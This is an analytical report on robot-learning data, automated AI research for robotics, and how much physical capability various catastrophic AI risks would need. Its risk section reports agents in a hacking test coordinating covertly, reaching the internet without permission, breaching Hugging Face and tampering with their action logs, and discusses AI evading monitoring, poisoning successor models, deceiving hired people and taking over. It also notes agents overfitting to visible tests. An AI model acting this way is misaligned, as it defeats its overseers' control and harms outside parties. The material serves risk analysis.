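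Developers can collect training data without a robot by giving people a gripper to hold or wear. Xiaomi collected over 100,000 hours this way in homes, shops, factories and offices. An AI model that reads images then wrote descriptions for the whole collection in about two weeks, which would have taken people far too long. *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* describes the wearable pincers, called "data hands", used by Generalist, an American robotics company. Generalist reports more than half a million hours of data. People using these devices can work at close to their natural speed and feel what they are holding. But the recordings don't show how a particular robot should move its arm to match the gripper's movements, so developers still need robot data afterwards. Xiaomi used about 10,000 further hours, most of them from robots.

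To test how much the handheld recordings help, Xiaomi's researchers trained several copies of a 5-billion-parameter model on different amounts of this data, gave each copy the same robot training, and had it do four household tasks in places it had never seen. The copy trained without handheld data succeeded 26% of the time. The success rate rose to 53% with about 2,500 hours of data, roughly 69% with 10,000 and 75% with 20,000. The 26% is useful for judging spillover because the copy without handheld data still had a general vision-language model and ordinary robot training. That copy failed every attempt at tidying shoes, a task on which the best-trained copy succeeded 75% of the time.

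### Learning from human video

Video of people working is the cheapest source to expand, and YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of footage. Goldberg doubted that such video would help much, because computer vision can follow a hand only approximately. He did not expect software to recover precise finger movements from two-dimensional images in the foreseeable future.

Later results suggest that approximate movement data is useful anyway. Ma and colleagues, a team from Peking University, NVIDIA and other institutions, assembled 50,000 hours of first-person video, about 41,000 of them from the internet, with software estimates of wrist positions. After learning from the video, their model trained on 50 robot demonstrations of each of 50 simulated tabletop tasks, all recorded in the same plain setting. They then tested it in altered settings.

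| Hours of human video | Success with new backgrounds | Success with backgrounds, clutter, lighting and table height all changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 49.1% | 21.5% |
| 5,000 | 62.4% | 32.2% |
| 50,000 | 73.2% | 42.9% |

In the original setting, all versions succeeded 87% to 89% of the time, so the video mostly helped the model handle changes to that setting. The video also reduced the need for teleoperation. In a separate test with new backgrounds, a model trained on 5,000 hours of video and five demonstrations per task beat a model trained on 50 demonstrations per task and no video.

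The results roughly fit a scaling law:

success rate = a + b × log₁₀(hours of video)

Each tenfold increase in video therefore adds the same number of percentage points, b. In the hardest test, b is about 8. By this rule, going from 43% to 90% would take about six more tenfold increases, or 50 billion hours of video, far more than Goldberg's 100,000 years. This calculation is meant to show the risk of relying on volume alone rather than to forecast how much video will be needed. With a longer period of robot training and extra cameras, the model reached 69% on the same kind of test from essentially the same video. A version that also learned from robot recordings and received a picture of the goal reached 85%.

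Other groups have found similar laws with different measures. In *HumanScale*, the error in predicting a robot's recorded movements fell steadily as human video grew from 100 to 5,000 hours. *EgoScale* (2026) found the same pattern in the error in predicting human movements, using over 20,000 hours, and found that this error strongly predicted how well real robots performed. Dyna reported a similar law for up to a million hours of human video. According to topicqueue's account of *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, average success on 14 tasks rose from 20% with 1,000 hours to 28% with 10,000, 45% with 100,000 and 53% with a million. Dyna claims there is no plateau, although the last tenfold increase added 8 points and the one before it added 17. These are the company's own figures.

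The content of the video matters more than the number of hours. When Ma and colleagues added hours of video, success rose faster if the new hours included new tasks and places than if they showed the same activities. Training on estimated hand movements also helped. A model that learned only to predict the video succeeded about 13% of the time with new backgrounds, while one that also learned to predict hand movements for half of the video reached 35% after the same amount of training. *EgoStudy* (2026) found that complete episodes and detailed captions helped as well. Collecting more web video without this preparation might therefore achieve little.

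It is less clear how much robot data a model needs before human video becomes useful. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) tested situations that appeared only in human video, and found that the video could nearly double performance once the model had trained on enough different scenes, tasks and robots. Ma and colleagues got large gains with no robot data before the video, but their model later trained on robot demonstrations of every test task. In their tests, 5,000 hours of human video was a better starting point than the same amount of robot data, with success rates of 52.3% and 45.6% on new backgrounds, perhaps because the human recordings were more varied. At 100 hours, robot data was slightly better.

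### Simulators and learned world models

Simulation requires mainly computation, and its scale has no obvious limit. It has worked well for drones, walking and even backflips. Handling objects is harder because success depends on small changes in contact, bending and friction that are difficult to measure and model. Goldberg points out that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. Robots trained in simulation therefore often fail with real objects.

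Simulated examples may be more useful for showing a robot what to do than for training it. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published in August 2026, describes placing a recording of a simulated robot in the model's working memory. The real robot then did the task, although the model had not been trained on simulated data. Generalist reports this only for a subset of tasks and gives no separate success rate.

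A learned world model predicts what a camera would see after a given action, and it learns physics from recordings instead of using equations written by engineers. The company 1X uses one to compare versions of its policies without running each on a real robot, and reports that the model's scores correlate highly with results from real tests. The model's predictions improve with more recordings of robots acting on their own, so it needs robot data too. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, caution that only the real world shows how a robot's actions turn out. A world model might still reduce the data a new robot needs. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) reports that DreamZero, a model that predicts video and movement together, adapted to a new robot after 30 minutes of recordings.

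### Robots already at work

Robots collect data while doing commercial work. Industry has thousands of robots, but most repeat one motion, such as a weld, and companies save few of the recordings. Goldberg therefore recommends starting with jobs in which the objects vary but the setting stays the same. Parcel-sorting robots from Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years while handling over 100 million packages. That is far more than the one year in his estimate, but nearly all of it comes from one kind of work. Ambi has used the data to expand into stacking parcels.

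Those machines still drop a package a few times an hour, and people then help remotely. Each machine handles about 500 packages an hour, based on 100 million packages in 22 years of operation, so even a success rate above 99% still requires human staff. Data from working robots can also become repetitive, since a robot that already grasps boxes well mostly records more good grasps of boxes. Luo and colleagues report that adding recordings of robots acting by themselves often brings modest gains that level off, and can even make a policy worse.

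### How well the newest models do

Physical Intelligence, a company that makes general robot models, observed in 2025 that developers usually tested robots in or near the places where they had recorded the training data. Its π0.5 model was an attempt to make robots work in unfamiliar places. According to TBPN Digest's *Physical Intelligence's PI05 robot can clean a home it has never seen* (2025), a summary of an interview with the company, earlier methods had a success rate near zero in unfamiliar homes. The table compares π0.5's result with later ones. The developers ran all these tests themselves.

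| Model and date | Test | Success | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, April 2025 | Chores in unfamiliar homes | 50% to 80% | TBPN Digest |
| GEN-1, April 2026 | Three tasks, each after about an hour of robot data | 99% | Generalist |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1, July 2026 | Four familiar tasks in unfamiliar places | 75% | *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* |
| GEN-1.5, August 2026 | Ten short tasks, each after one demonstration | 59% | Generalist |
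| HumanWAM-Goal, November 2026 | Twenty tasks with no further training | 30.5% | Ma and colleagues |

The tests differ too much for a ranking, but success is highest where the robot has practised the exact task. On the same three tasks, GEN-1's predecessor averaged 64% and a model without prior training 19%. Generalist acknowledges that GEN-1 doesn't reach 99% on every task it was tested on. GEN-1.5's tasks were simple, such as opening a zip, and its success rate rose to 83% after ten small training updates on five minutes of data per task. humanoid.guide's *Generalist unveils GEN-1.5 for one shot physical learning* notes that the company's announcement included no independent validation.

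The last row gives the best evidence on how much human video helps real robots do tasks without further training. With 14,600 hours of robot data alone, the model succeeded 20% of the time. Adding 45,900 hours of human video raised this to 30.5%, a clear gain, though the model still failed about 70% of the time.

Unfamiliar combinations of tasks also remain difficult. RoboCasa365, a simulated kitchen test, includes long tasks that the training data don't cover. Xiaomi's model succeeded at 32.1% of them, compared with 14.9% for the best earlier system and 1.7% for a version of NVIDIA's GR00T. Xiaomi's researchers ran or compiled that comparison, and NVIDIA has since released a newer GR00T.

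Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports some ability to combine skills. The company had collected no demonstrations of cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, and a robot asked to do it made a few false starts and finished only part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The company then used those instructions to train a second model to give them, so the robot learned the task without further teleoperation. This suggests that language could replace some demonstrations, though the company found two recordings in its data of a robot closing an air fryer.

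### Data, algorithms or hardware

Roboticists disagree about whether more data will be enough, according to The Robot Report. Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA expect the approach that worked for chatbots to produce highly capable humanoid robots within a few years. Goldberg would combine learning with older engineering methods, such as explicit calculations of how an arm should move, so that robots become reliable enough to work and collect data. His company sells machines built this way, so he has a financial interest in the approach.

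Xiaomi's researchers concluded from their experiments that the amount of data was the main bottleneck. Increasing the model's size from 2.6 to 10.5 billion parameters raised success from 61% to 79%, a smaller gain than the one from handheld recordings. But better methods can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. Ma and colleagues kept their data fixed at 1,000 hours of video and changed how their model uses predicted video and represents hand positions. Success with new backgrounds rose from 46.4% to 62.0%. Their original design would have needed about ten times as much video for the same gain. An automated researcher could look for such improvements without recording more people, provided that the simulated tests predict how real robots perform.

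Dwarkesh Patel argues that people need little practice to operate existing robots, which suggests that hardware isn't what limits them. The operator uses the robot's own motors and often sees only what its cameras see. If she can make it fold a towel, the motors and cameras are good enough for that task, and the robot's failure to do it alone must come from its software. Physical Intelligence, which had recorded laundry folding on a small two-armed robot, tested its model π0.7 on folding laundry with two heavy industrial arms for which it had no folding data. The model succeeded as often as expert operators using those arms for the first time.

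Those operators averaged 375 hours of experience, and Goldberg says that teleoperation takes extensive skill and patience. The arms were also heavy and hard to steer, and their grippers were imprecise, so hardware probably held back both the people and the model. Their equal success on one task doesn't show how much either would improve with better grippers.

The lack of touch data is a stronger objection. Teleoperators usually work without force feedback, so they judge a grip by eye and their recordings contain little information about pressure. In *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026), Goldberg emphasises friction and touch as reasons why physical work is hard to learn. Success at folding towels is weak evidence of success at tasks that people do by feel, such as finding a coin in a pocket. Still, sight may be enough for more of these tasks than one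 would expect. topicqueue reports that Dyna's robot never turned a key in a lockbox when trained on up to 100,000 hours of video, but succeeded 90% of the time when trained on a million.

A human operator also hides reliability problems. She notices a slipping cup and corrects her grip, whereas a robot working alone must do this thousands of times while its grippers wear and its sensors drift. Physical Intelligence told interviewers that it wanted 98% to 99% reliability before selling to consumers and described a timeline of 15 years. A partner company quoted by Physical Intelligence reports that newer models pack orders faster and more successfully, but it still keeps a team to intervene remotely.

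People have also complained that robots are slow, and here software may have been much of the problem. Generalist's GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with roughly 34 for earlier models, and can work faster than the people who demonstrated the task. Generalist also redesigned some of its hardware and controls, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of software.

Better robot hands could also make existing data more useful. *EgoScale* predicts that human video will transfer to robots more easily as their hands become more like human ones. A company would still have to manufacture the new hands and install them on its robots, which takes time even if an automated researcher finishes the design in a day.

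## What automated research has done for robot learning

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that robotics is "primarily an ML algorithms problem" rather than a hardware problem, and that automated AI researchers would probably solve it. He recognised that robots have no equivalent of the internet's text to learn from, but expected general models, simulation and better reinforcement learning to make up for this.

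Using automated researchers to improve robot learning would be redirected research. They could write the reward functions used to train robots, adjust a simulator until skills learned in it also work on a real machine, and invent practice tasks. They could also choose which demonstrations people should record, redesign the model, and repair policies that fail. Nearly all of this is programming and data analysis, which language models already do well, and researchers have built systems that do each of these jobs.

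### Rewards and simulators

Eureka, which Yecheng Jason Ma and others built in 2023, automated the writing of reward functions. A reward for spinning a pen might add points for speed and subtract points for dropping it, and engineers usually adjust such formulas by hand. In Eureka, a language model writes several candidate formulas as code, and the system trains a policy in simulation with each one. It then measures how well each policy does the task and gives the language model the results, along with statistics on each part of the formula, so that the model can write a better batch. Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, with an average improvement of 52%.

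The language model never changed, and researchers supplied the final measure of success. Without such an outside measure, a loop could get steadily better at the wrong thing. Luo and colleagues give the example of a reward that teaches a robot to lift objects faster while gripping them too hard.

DrEureka (2024), from the same group, addressed the gap between simulation and reality. It first trained a policy with an automatically written reward, then ran that policy in simulators with altered physics to find where it stopped working. Based on those results, a language model chose how much to vary properties such as friction during a second round of training. Too little variation leaves a robot unprepared for a real floor, and too much makes the task needlessly hard to learn. The resulting policies worked on a real four-legged robot and a real robotic hand without further training, and the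 four-legged robot could walk on a yoga ball. However, DrEureka did not use data from the real robots to adjust the simulator.

Later systems needed much less computation for the search. Luo and colleagues report that CARD used about 14,000 tokens per task, compared with about 663,000 for Eureka. CARD checked whether a proposed reward ranked recorded successes above recorded failures, and trained a policy only if it did.

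### Fifteen rounds of practice in a simulator

In *Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) automated more of the process. A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, controls the robot in place of a trained policy. It follows written instructions and calls programs from a library of skills such as picking and placing. Between rounds of practice, a second model, Claude Fable 5.1, rewrites the skills and the instructions.

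The system began by studying recordings of real robots and building related tasks in a simulator. People checked the programs that judge success. Practice on the 22 tasks then proceeded in rounds.

1. Gemini attempts every task five times, using only information that a real robot would have. A second copy starts from the same positions but also receives the exact location of every object from the simulator.
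2. Fable compares the two sets of attempts, along with video of real robots where available, and looks for the first thing that went wrong. If both copies fail, the skill program itself may be at fault.
3. Fable writes at most one revision for each task that still has failures.
4. The system tests each revision on all 22 tasks. It rejects any revision that doesn't raise the average, or that costs a single task more than one of its five successes.
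5. The system merges the best of the remaining revisions and tests the combination in the same way.
6. If the combination passes, it becomes the starting point for the next round. Otherwise the system goes back to the previous version.

Over 15 rounds, the success rate from new starting positions rose from 28.6% to 95.0%, and the skill library grew from 15 to 38. The robot had often released bottles near a bin without checking that they had cleared the rim. The revised skill checks the whole path, guides the bottle itself over the rim and confirms that it landed inside.

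Wang and colleagues also compared the gains from better language models with the gains from directed research. They gave four leading models a standard set of robot tools and no practice. Success rates ranged from 45.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 60.0% for GPT-6 Astra Pro. Gemini scored 48.6%, about half its score when it used the skills and instructions produced by practice. Directing research at these tasks therefore helped far more than switching to a stronger model. However, the comparison favours the practised system because it had practised the same 22 tasks from other starting positions.

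Four of the tasks test whether the gains carry over to other tasks. Fable never analysed failures on these four or wrote revisions for them, but the system did use them to reject harmful changes. The table shows successes out of ten.

| Task | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 12 | Round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving onto a plate | 1 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Handing an object from one arm to the other | 3 | 4 | 9 | 7 | 10 |
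| Transferring an object | 4 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Closing a sunglasses case | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Successes across the four tasks rose from 20 out of 40 in round 3 to 39 in round 4. Round 4 changed only the written instructions, not the skills, to encourage Gemini to act on its current estimates instead of repeatedly asking for more camera observations. Most of the transfer therefore seems to have come from a better working habit, much as in the experiments on language models. Later changes to the skills could also reduce performance. On plate grasping, a separate task that gave no feedback, the robot succeeded ten times out of ten in rounds 10 and 11 but later dropped to six.

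Wang and colleagues then tested the final system on a real robot, after applying the same calibration to it and the competing systems. It succeeded in all 30 attempts, ten each at putting a ball in a drawer and closing it, folding a towel, and passing a bowl between the robot's hands. GPT-6 Astra Pro with the standard tools succeeded in 14 of 30 attempts, and Gemini in 3. But ten attempts per task is a small sample. A robot with a true success rate of only 74% would succeed ten times in a row about 5% of the time.

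### Coding agents with their own robots

In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), coding agents do research on real robots. People record a few minutes of successes and failures, and the agents use these recordings to write programs that judge each attempt and put the objects back for the next one. The agents can't change these programs once people have approved them. Each agent then gets a robot, some training code and a goal, such as 50 successes in a row at inserting a pin. The agent reads research papers, changes the learning algorithm, runs the robot and studies recordings of its attempts.

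In one run on pin insertion, a team of agents tried dozens of ideas, and a few produced most of the progress. The best idea, which kept the policy close to the demonstrations while it learned by trial and error, raised the success rate by 10.8 percentage points. Later adjustments, such as changing the amount of data in each training step, added about one point each.

Using eight robots instead of one cut the time for pin insertion from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes, and the time for pushing a T-shaped block into place from about five hours to two. Eight times as many robots made the research only about two and a half times as fast. The agents spent more of their time reading one another's work while the robots stood idle, and at eight robots their token use rose much faster than the number of robots.

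Xiao and colleagues report success rates of 99% on several delicate tasks, but they count a trial as successful if the robot completes the task within eight tries. If the tries were independent, a policy that worked only 44% of the time would reach 99% by this measure. Real retries are not independent, because the robot can respond to what went wrong, and recovering from mistakes is a useful skill. Still, the figure isn't comparable with success rates from single attempts.

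There is some evidence that coding agents can do better than human engineers. Luo and colleagues describe a benchmark, RoboCoach-Bench, on which policies that agents developed for 32 simulated tasks succeeded 73% of the time on average, compared with 60% for policies from expert-written code. On four real tasks, the agents' policies succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 51% for policies that people had configured. These results support Aschenbrenner's claim fairly directly, at least for improving one task at a time. But agents may overfit to the tests they can see. On another simulated benchmark, RLE-Bench, they improved on the tests available to them but lost 19 to 41 points out of 100 when the researchers added disturbances the agents hadn't known about.

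### A robot that acts better and a procedure that teaches better

Luo and colleagues distinguish improving what a robot does from improving how it learns. A company that wanted robotics to accelerate would need to improve the learning too. To show that learning has improved, researchers have to train two identical robots with the same resources, one using the old training procedure and one using the new, and find that the new procedure produces the better robot.

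One of the experiments they review shows that two policies can be equally good at a task but differ greatly as sources of training data. Two specialist policies both learned to pick up a cube every time, and each supplied 200 successful recordings for training a general policy. The general policy succeeded in 30 of 30 attempts when trained on the first set and in 16 of 30 when trained on the second. Only the first set included recoveries from the awkward positions that the general policy tended to get into.

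In software, an AI that becomes a better programmer also becomes better at editing the code that trains its successor. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that robots generally lack this connection. A policy that grasps objects more reliably is no better at editing a training script. Language models did the research in the experiments above, and nothing the robots learned made those models better researchers. Robotics can therefore benefit from automated AI research without contributing much to it.

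Robot improvement could still become recursive if the system that revises the training procedure learned from its own revisions. Luo and colleagues propose testing this in two parts. In the first, researchers compare how well two copies of the system handle new failures, one with the lessons from past repairs and one without. In the second, the system uses its lessons to revise itself. The new version has to beat both its predecessor and a version that the system produced without the lessons.

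Luo and colleagues found no physical experiment that isolates either effect. Zhou and colleagues use a different scheme, from L0 to L5, and reserve L5 for recursive gains verified by an independent evaluator. They conclude that the literature "does not yet demonstrate" physical recursive self-improvement. The comparison is possible in software. In the simulated robot task from *Hyperagents*, agents that could rewrite their own improvement procedure did better than agents that couldn't.

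The missing evidence weakens the case for an intelligence explosion within robotics. It is less of an objection to Aschenbrenner's argument, because robots could improve quickly without recursively improving themselves, as long as the language models doing the research kept getting better. His argument would require those models to find good methods and to tell, in reasonable time, which ones worked.

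### The cost of finding out what works

Suppose an automated researcher has a policy that succeeds 80% of the time and wants to know whether a change has raised the rate to 90%. A standard formula gives the number of attempts needed with each policy:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. For success rates of 80% and 90%, n is 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 200 attempts per policy. Testing both policies takes 400 attempts, or about 13 robot-hours at two minutes each, including the time to put the objects back. A laboratory would need about 550 robots working around the clock to make 1,000 such comparisons a day.

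The cost depends heavily on the size of the improvement.

| Success rates to tell apart | Attempts per policy | Robot-hours per comparison | Robots needed for 1,000 comparisons a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 90% | 17 | 1 | about 50 |
| 80% and 90% | 200 | 13 | about 550 |
| 90% and 95% | 430 | 29 | about 1,200 |
| 98% and 99% | 2,300 | 154 | about 6,400 |

Early progress takes little testing to detect, which helps explain how the agents in *ENPIRE* could master a task in an afternoon. The last steps towards the reliability that businesses want take far more. The figures are also for one task, and checking that a change helps on each of 50 household tasks would take 50 times as long, unless the researcher needed only an average across them.

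A large company could afford 550 robots, so physical trials slow research but don't stop it. Still, that would be a lot of robots by the standards of past research. Luo and colleagues cite AutoRT, a Google project that used 53 robots and collected about 77,000 attempts in seven months. That is enough to tell an 80% success rate from a 90% one about 190 times. The same laboratory could run 1,000 tests of ordinary software in minutes.

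Better statistics can reduce the number of trials needed. AnyRank, a method Luo and colleagues describe, concentrates trials on the policies that are hardest to tell apart and needs up to 50% fewer than earlier rigorous methods. Testing many changes against a single set of results for the old policy would also save nearly half the trials, but grippers wear and cameras drift, so the old results gradually become unreliable. Some of the trials saved would have to go towards repeating tests, because if 1,000 changes in a day had no real effect, about 25 would still look like improvements at this level of confidence.

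Two minutes per attempt may also be an underestimate for robots that a large language model controls directly. In an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra on a humanoid robot, the model spent about 90% of each run deliberating, and one attempt took more than an hour. Simulators can hide this delay because simulated time stops while the model deliberates. Faster chips and smaller models should help a great deal, so the delay will probably shrink sooner than the time it takes to move and reset objects.

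### When a simulator can replace the trial

An automated researcher could test 1,000 ideas in simulation and try only the best 50 on real robots. At 13 robot-hours each, those 50 comparisons would keep about 28 robots busy for a day, while testing all 1,000 ideas would take about 550. The saving is real only if ideas that do well in simulation also do well on real robots.

The evidence on whether performance in simulation predicts performance on real robots is mixed. The 2024 paper on SIMPLER, a simulator that reproduces particular real robot set-ups, reported a strong correlation between the two, as 1X did for its learned world model. Wang and colleagues' results allow a rougher check. The three systems they tested on a real robot ranked in the same order as in simulation, with success rates of 49%, 60% and 95% in simulation and 10%, 47% and 100% in reality.

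Simulated and real results matched much less closely on individual tasks. Pairing each of the three real tasks with its nearest simulated equivalent gives a correlation of about 0.57 across the nine results. GPT-6 Astra Pro never folded a towel in the simulator but did so in nine of ten real attempts. The test for success was less strict on the real robot, and the simulated and real tasks were not identical, so 0.57 probably understates how well a carefully matched simulator would predict real results.

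Even a high correlation between simulated and real success can mislead an automated researcher, because such correlations usually come from comparing very different policies. Suppose the real success rates of a group of policies have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and the simulator's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 12 points. The correlation is then 0.90. If the researcher uses the same simulator to compare small revisions of one policy, and the revisions' real success rates have a standard deviation of only 5 points, the correlation drops to 0.38. The simulator's errors are the same size as before, but they are now larger than the differences between the revisions.

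Screening ideas in simulation works better when simulated results correlate more strongly with real ones. If the results follow a normal distribution, the best 50 of 1,000 ideas in the simulator would average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean in reality when the correlation is 0.90, but only 0.8 when it is 0.38. Screening would still be worthwhile at the lower correlation, since it takes few resources, but the researcher would miss many of the best ideas. Simulation therefore saves the most robot time on large early improvements, which are also the easiest to confirm on hardware.

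A policy trained in a simulator can also learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. In PlayWorld, a system that uses a learned world model, prolonged training kept raising the predicted reward while success on the real robot fell. World models trained mostly on successful attempts are especially vulnerable to this. One model fine-tuned on successes rated 90% of failed attempts as looking like successes, and further training on failures cut this to 33%.

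The programs that judge real attempts make mistakes too. FailBench tested 13 models that judge from images whether a robot succeeded. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would score 0.5, and none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on contact between parts. The agents in *ENPIRE* avoided some of these errors by writing a judge for each task that combined camera images with measurements of force and position. That approach works for putting a pin in a hole, but someone has to check each new judge, and it is hard to see what sensor could measure whether a robot had cleaned a kitchen well enough.

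## How much spillover a serious risk requires

The limits on spillover are reassuring about some disasters and almost irrelevant to others, because different disasters require different abilities. Slow progress in robotics, for example, would not stop a cyber attack.

The September 2026 GovAI paper describes three ways in which an intelligence explosion could increase risk. Dangers such as biological and cyber attacks would arrive sooner, leaving society less time to avoid them or adapt. People would do less of the AI R&D and could lose the expertise to notice when something had gone wrong. And whoever had the best AI systems might outwit the courts, rivals and officials who normally limit their power. The loss of human oversight requires very little spillover, since it happens within AI R&D.

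The table separates five outcomes. The entries are rough judgements about what an AI would have to contribute.

| Outcome | Abilities it needs | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control inside a laboratory | AI R&D, evading monitoring, some hacking | Robots, biology, persuading the public |
| Large cyber attack | Hacking, carrying out a long operation | Robots, biology |
| Engineered pandemic | Biology, laboratory work | Robots, if people do the laboratory work |
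| Seizure of power | Strategy, and the obedience or replacement of officials and soldiers | Biology, and robots while people still obey |
| Decisive military advantage | Strategy, and either hacking or weapons design and production | Persuading the public |

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists takeover by AI and takeover by the people who control it as separate dangers. Takeover by people requires considerably less spillover, because they can supply whatever the AI lacks. A president who wants to stay in office illegally already has ministers, police and a legal claim to be obeyed, so he might need AI only to do the work of officials who refuse. An AI acting on its own would start with none of these.

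### Risks that need only AI research and hacking

An AI that does most of a company's AI R&D writes much of the code that trains its successor, and perhaps some of the code that monitors it. The GovAI paper warns that a misaligned system (one with goals its developers did not intend) could "poison" the development of later models or evade the measures meant to contain it. To do this, the system would need skill at AI research and some ability to avoid detection, but not knowledge of biology or influence over the public.

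The paper's main example is an incident from July 2026. OpenAI was having about 1,200 of its agents take hacking tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. None of this required robots. But the agents were taking a hacking test, so their skill may have come from direct training, which makes it poor evidence of spillover. Breaking into one company is also much easier than continuing to run on other people's computers while the owners search for the intruder.

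Smaller lapses seem to be common. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most of these incidents are not known to have caused real-world harm.

A large number of AI hackers could make up for some lack of skill. The GovAI paper estimates that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model needs about 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work. That is enough for 20 million researchers, though the paper allows for a factor of ten either way. If a day of hacking took about as many tokens, 1% of the low estimate of 2 million would still be 20,000 full-time hackers. These figures assume that expert-level systems will need no more computing power to run than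 today's, and that OpenAI would use its computers for nothing else.

An AI that hacks successfully can also steal money or use stolen accounts to rent computers, and money can buy many of the abilities it lacks. For example, it can pay a technician to install a server.

### People in place of robots

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Forethought researchers Davidson and Hadshar (2025) try to estimate how far AI could go by directing human workers. They describe three stages of rapid physical growth, starting with AI-directed human labour, followed by fully autonomous robot factories and then nanotechnology. In the first stage, workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch them work and advise each of them in real time. The AI would also improve the processes of whole factories and coordinate large projects. This stage needs only better thinking, so it could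 begin before robots can do the work, though regulation and the pace at which people adapt might slow it down.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold.

| Source of the gain | Increase in output |
|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2-fold |
| Better-run organisations | about 3-fold |
| More manual workers, as office workers change jobs | about 2-fold |
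| Together | about 10-fold |

Davidson and Hadshar base the first figure on studies finding that the very best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and the second on differences between firms. Advice can't give a firm everything that makes its rivals productive, such as their machines, so they compare average firms with very good firms, rather than the best. The studies find that these very good firms are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as average ones. Taking the lowest figures for workers and firms, and leaving out the change of jobs, gives a gain of about 2.6 times. They call their work a rough research note, and the tenfold figure seems to me too high for an economy that had no time to build more machines.

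A dangerous AI, however, would need to get only a modest number of people to follow instructions, not improve a whole economy. AI agents can already recruit staff, as Luna did for its shop in San Francisco. But people who understand what they are doing may refuse or go to the police. An AI could pay them, deceive them or split the work so that nobody sees its purpose, but these all take some skill at managing people, and in the persuasion experiments, changes of opinion mostly faded within months. A government would have less trouble because it can compel workers to wear the sensors.

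Laboratory work is harder to direct than lifting and carrying. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with AI advice did no better than novices without it. Engineering a pandemic therefore probably requires either people with practical training or much better guidance than mid-2025 models could give.

### What lasting power takes

An AI could shut down a hospital by hacking, but it would need other abilities to keep a country running. If it took control, it would depend on power stations, replacement chips and the people who maintain both, and those people could switch it off. The GovAI paper acknowledges that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation all take time.

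Davidson and Hadshar write that many routes to AI takeover involve AI controlling new physical infrastructure. They expect physical growth to start later than the intelligence explosion and to be slower at first. A company can run millions of copies of a model as soon as training ends, but would need years to build millions of humanoid robots even after perfecting the design.

Davidson and Hadshar's figures allow a rough estimate of how long it would take to reach a billion robots. The world has about 4 million factory robots, so reaching a billion takes eight doublings. They tentatively suggest that robots able to build more robots might double in number in about a year, and they expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If the growth rate doubles after every three, the first three doublings last a year each, the next three last six months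 each and the last two last three months each, for a total of five years. If it doubles after every one, the total is about two years, and if it doubles after every five, the total is six and a half. Shortages of materials could lengthen all of these estimates, which count only the time after robots can do every job in the supply chain.

A lead in AI research might not decide which country first gains a lasting military advantage. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to general AI and still win industrial dominance. If they could, a country would need much more than the best automated researchers to gain that advantage.

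One military danger requires no spillover. According to GovAI's summary, even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke conflict. A government that expected a rival's AI research to produce unbeatable weapons might attack first, even if those weapons were in fact ten years away.

### How much time a delay would buy

The GovAI paper lists a long gap between narrow and general superhuman ability as one reason for hope. Systems might surpass people at hacking and mathematics long before they surpass them at everything, which would give society more time to respond. How much more time depends on what causes the gap.

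Assuming full automation, no other bottlenecks and average estimates of the returns to research, the paper calculates that each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, AI progress would reach ten times today's pace after about 17 months. Suppose that, at today's pace, AI would master military planning two years after mastering AI R&D. At the faster pace, that gap would shrink to about ten weeks if better software is all that's missing, but it would stay at two years if the delay comes from waiting for a factory or a field trial.

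Institutions can fail to use even a real delay. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that speeding up technology is like slowing down everything that doesn't speed up with it. A century of technical change in a decade would be like living through the century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They mention that American regulators held a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the rules require 15 days' public notice.

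Governments also need to know that AI research has been automated, or any delay before it causes harm would not help them. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI R&D accelerates enormously in secret inside companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start operating outside them.

Defence may need more spillover than attack. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each patient. If AI does little to improve robotics and manufacturing, a pandemic could therefore be worse. According to the GovAI paper, attack and defence in hacking are likely to advance at similar speeds, though human procedures could slow defenders down.

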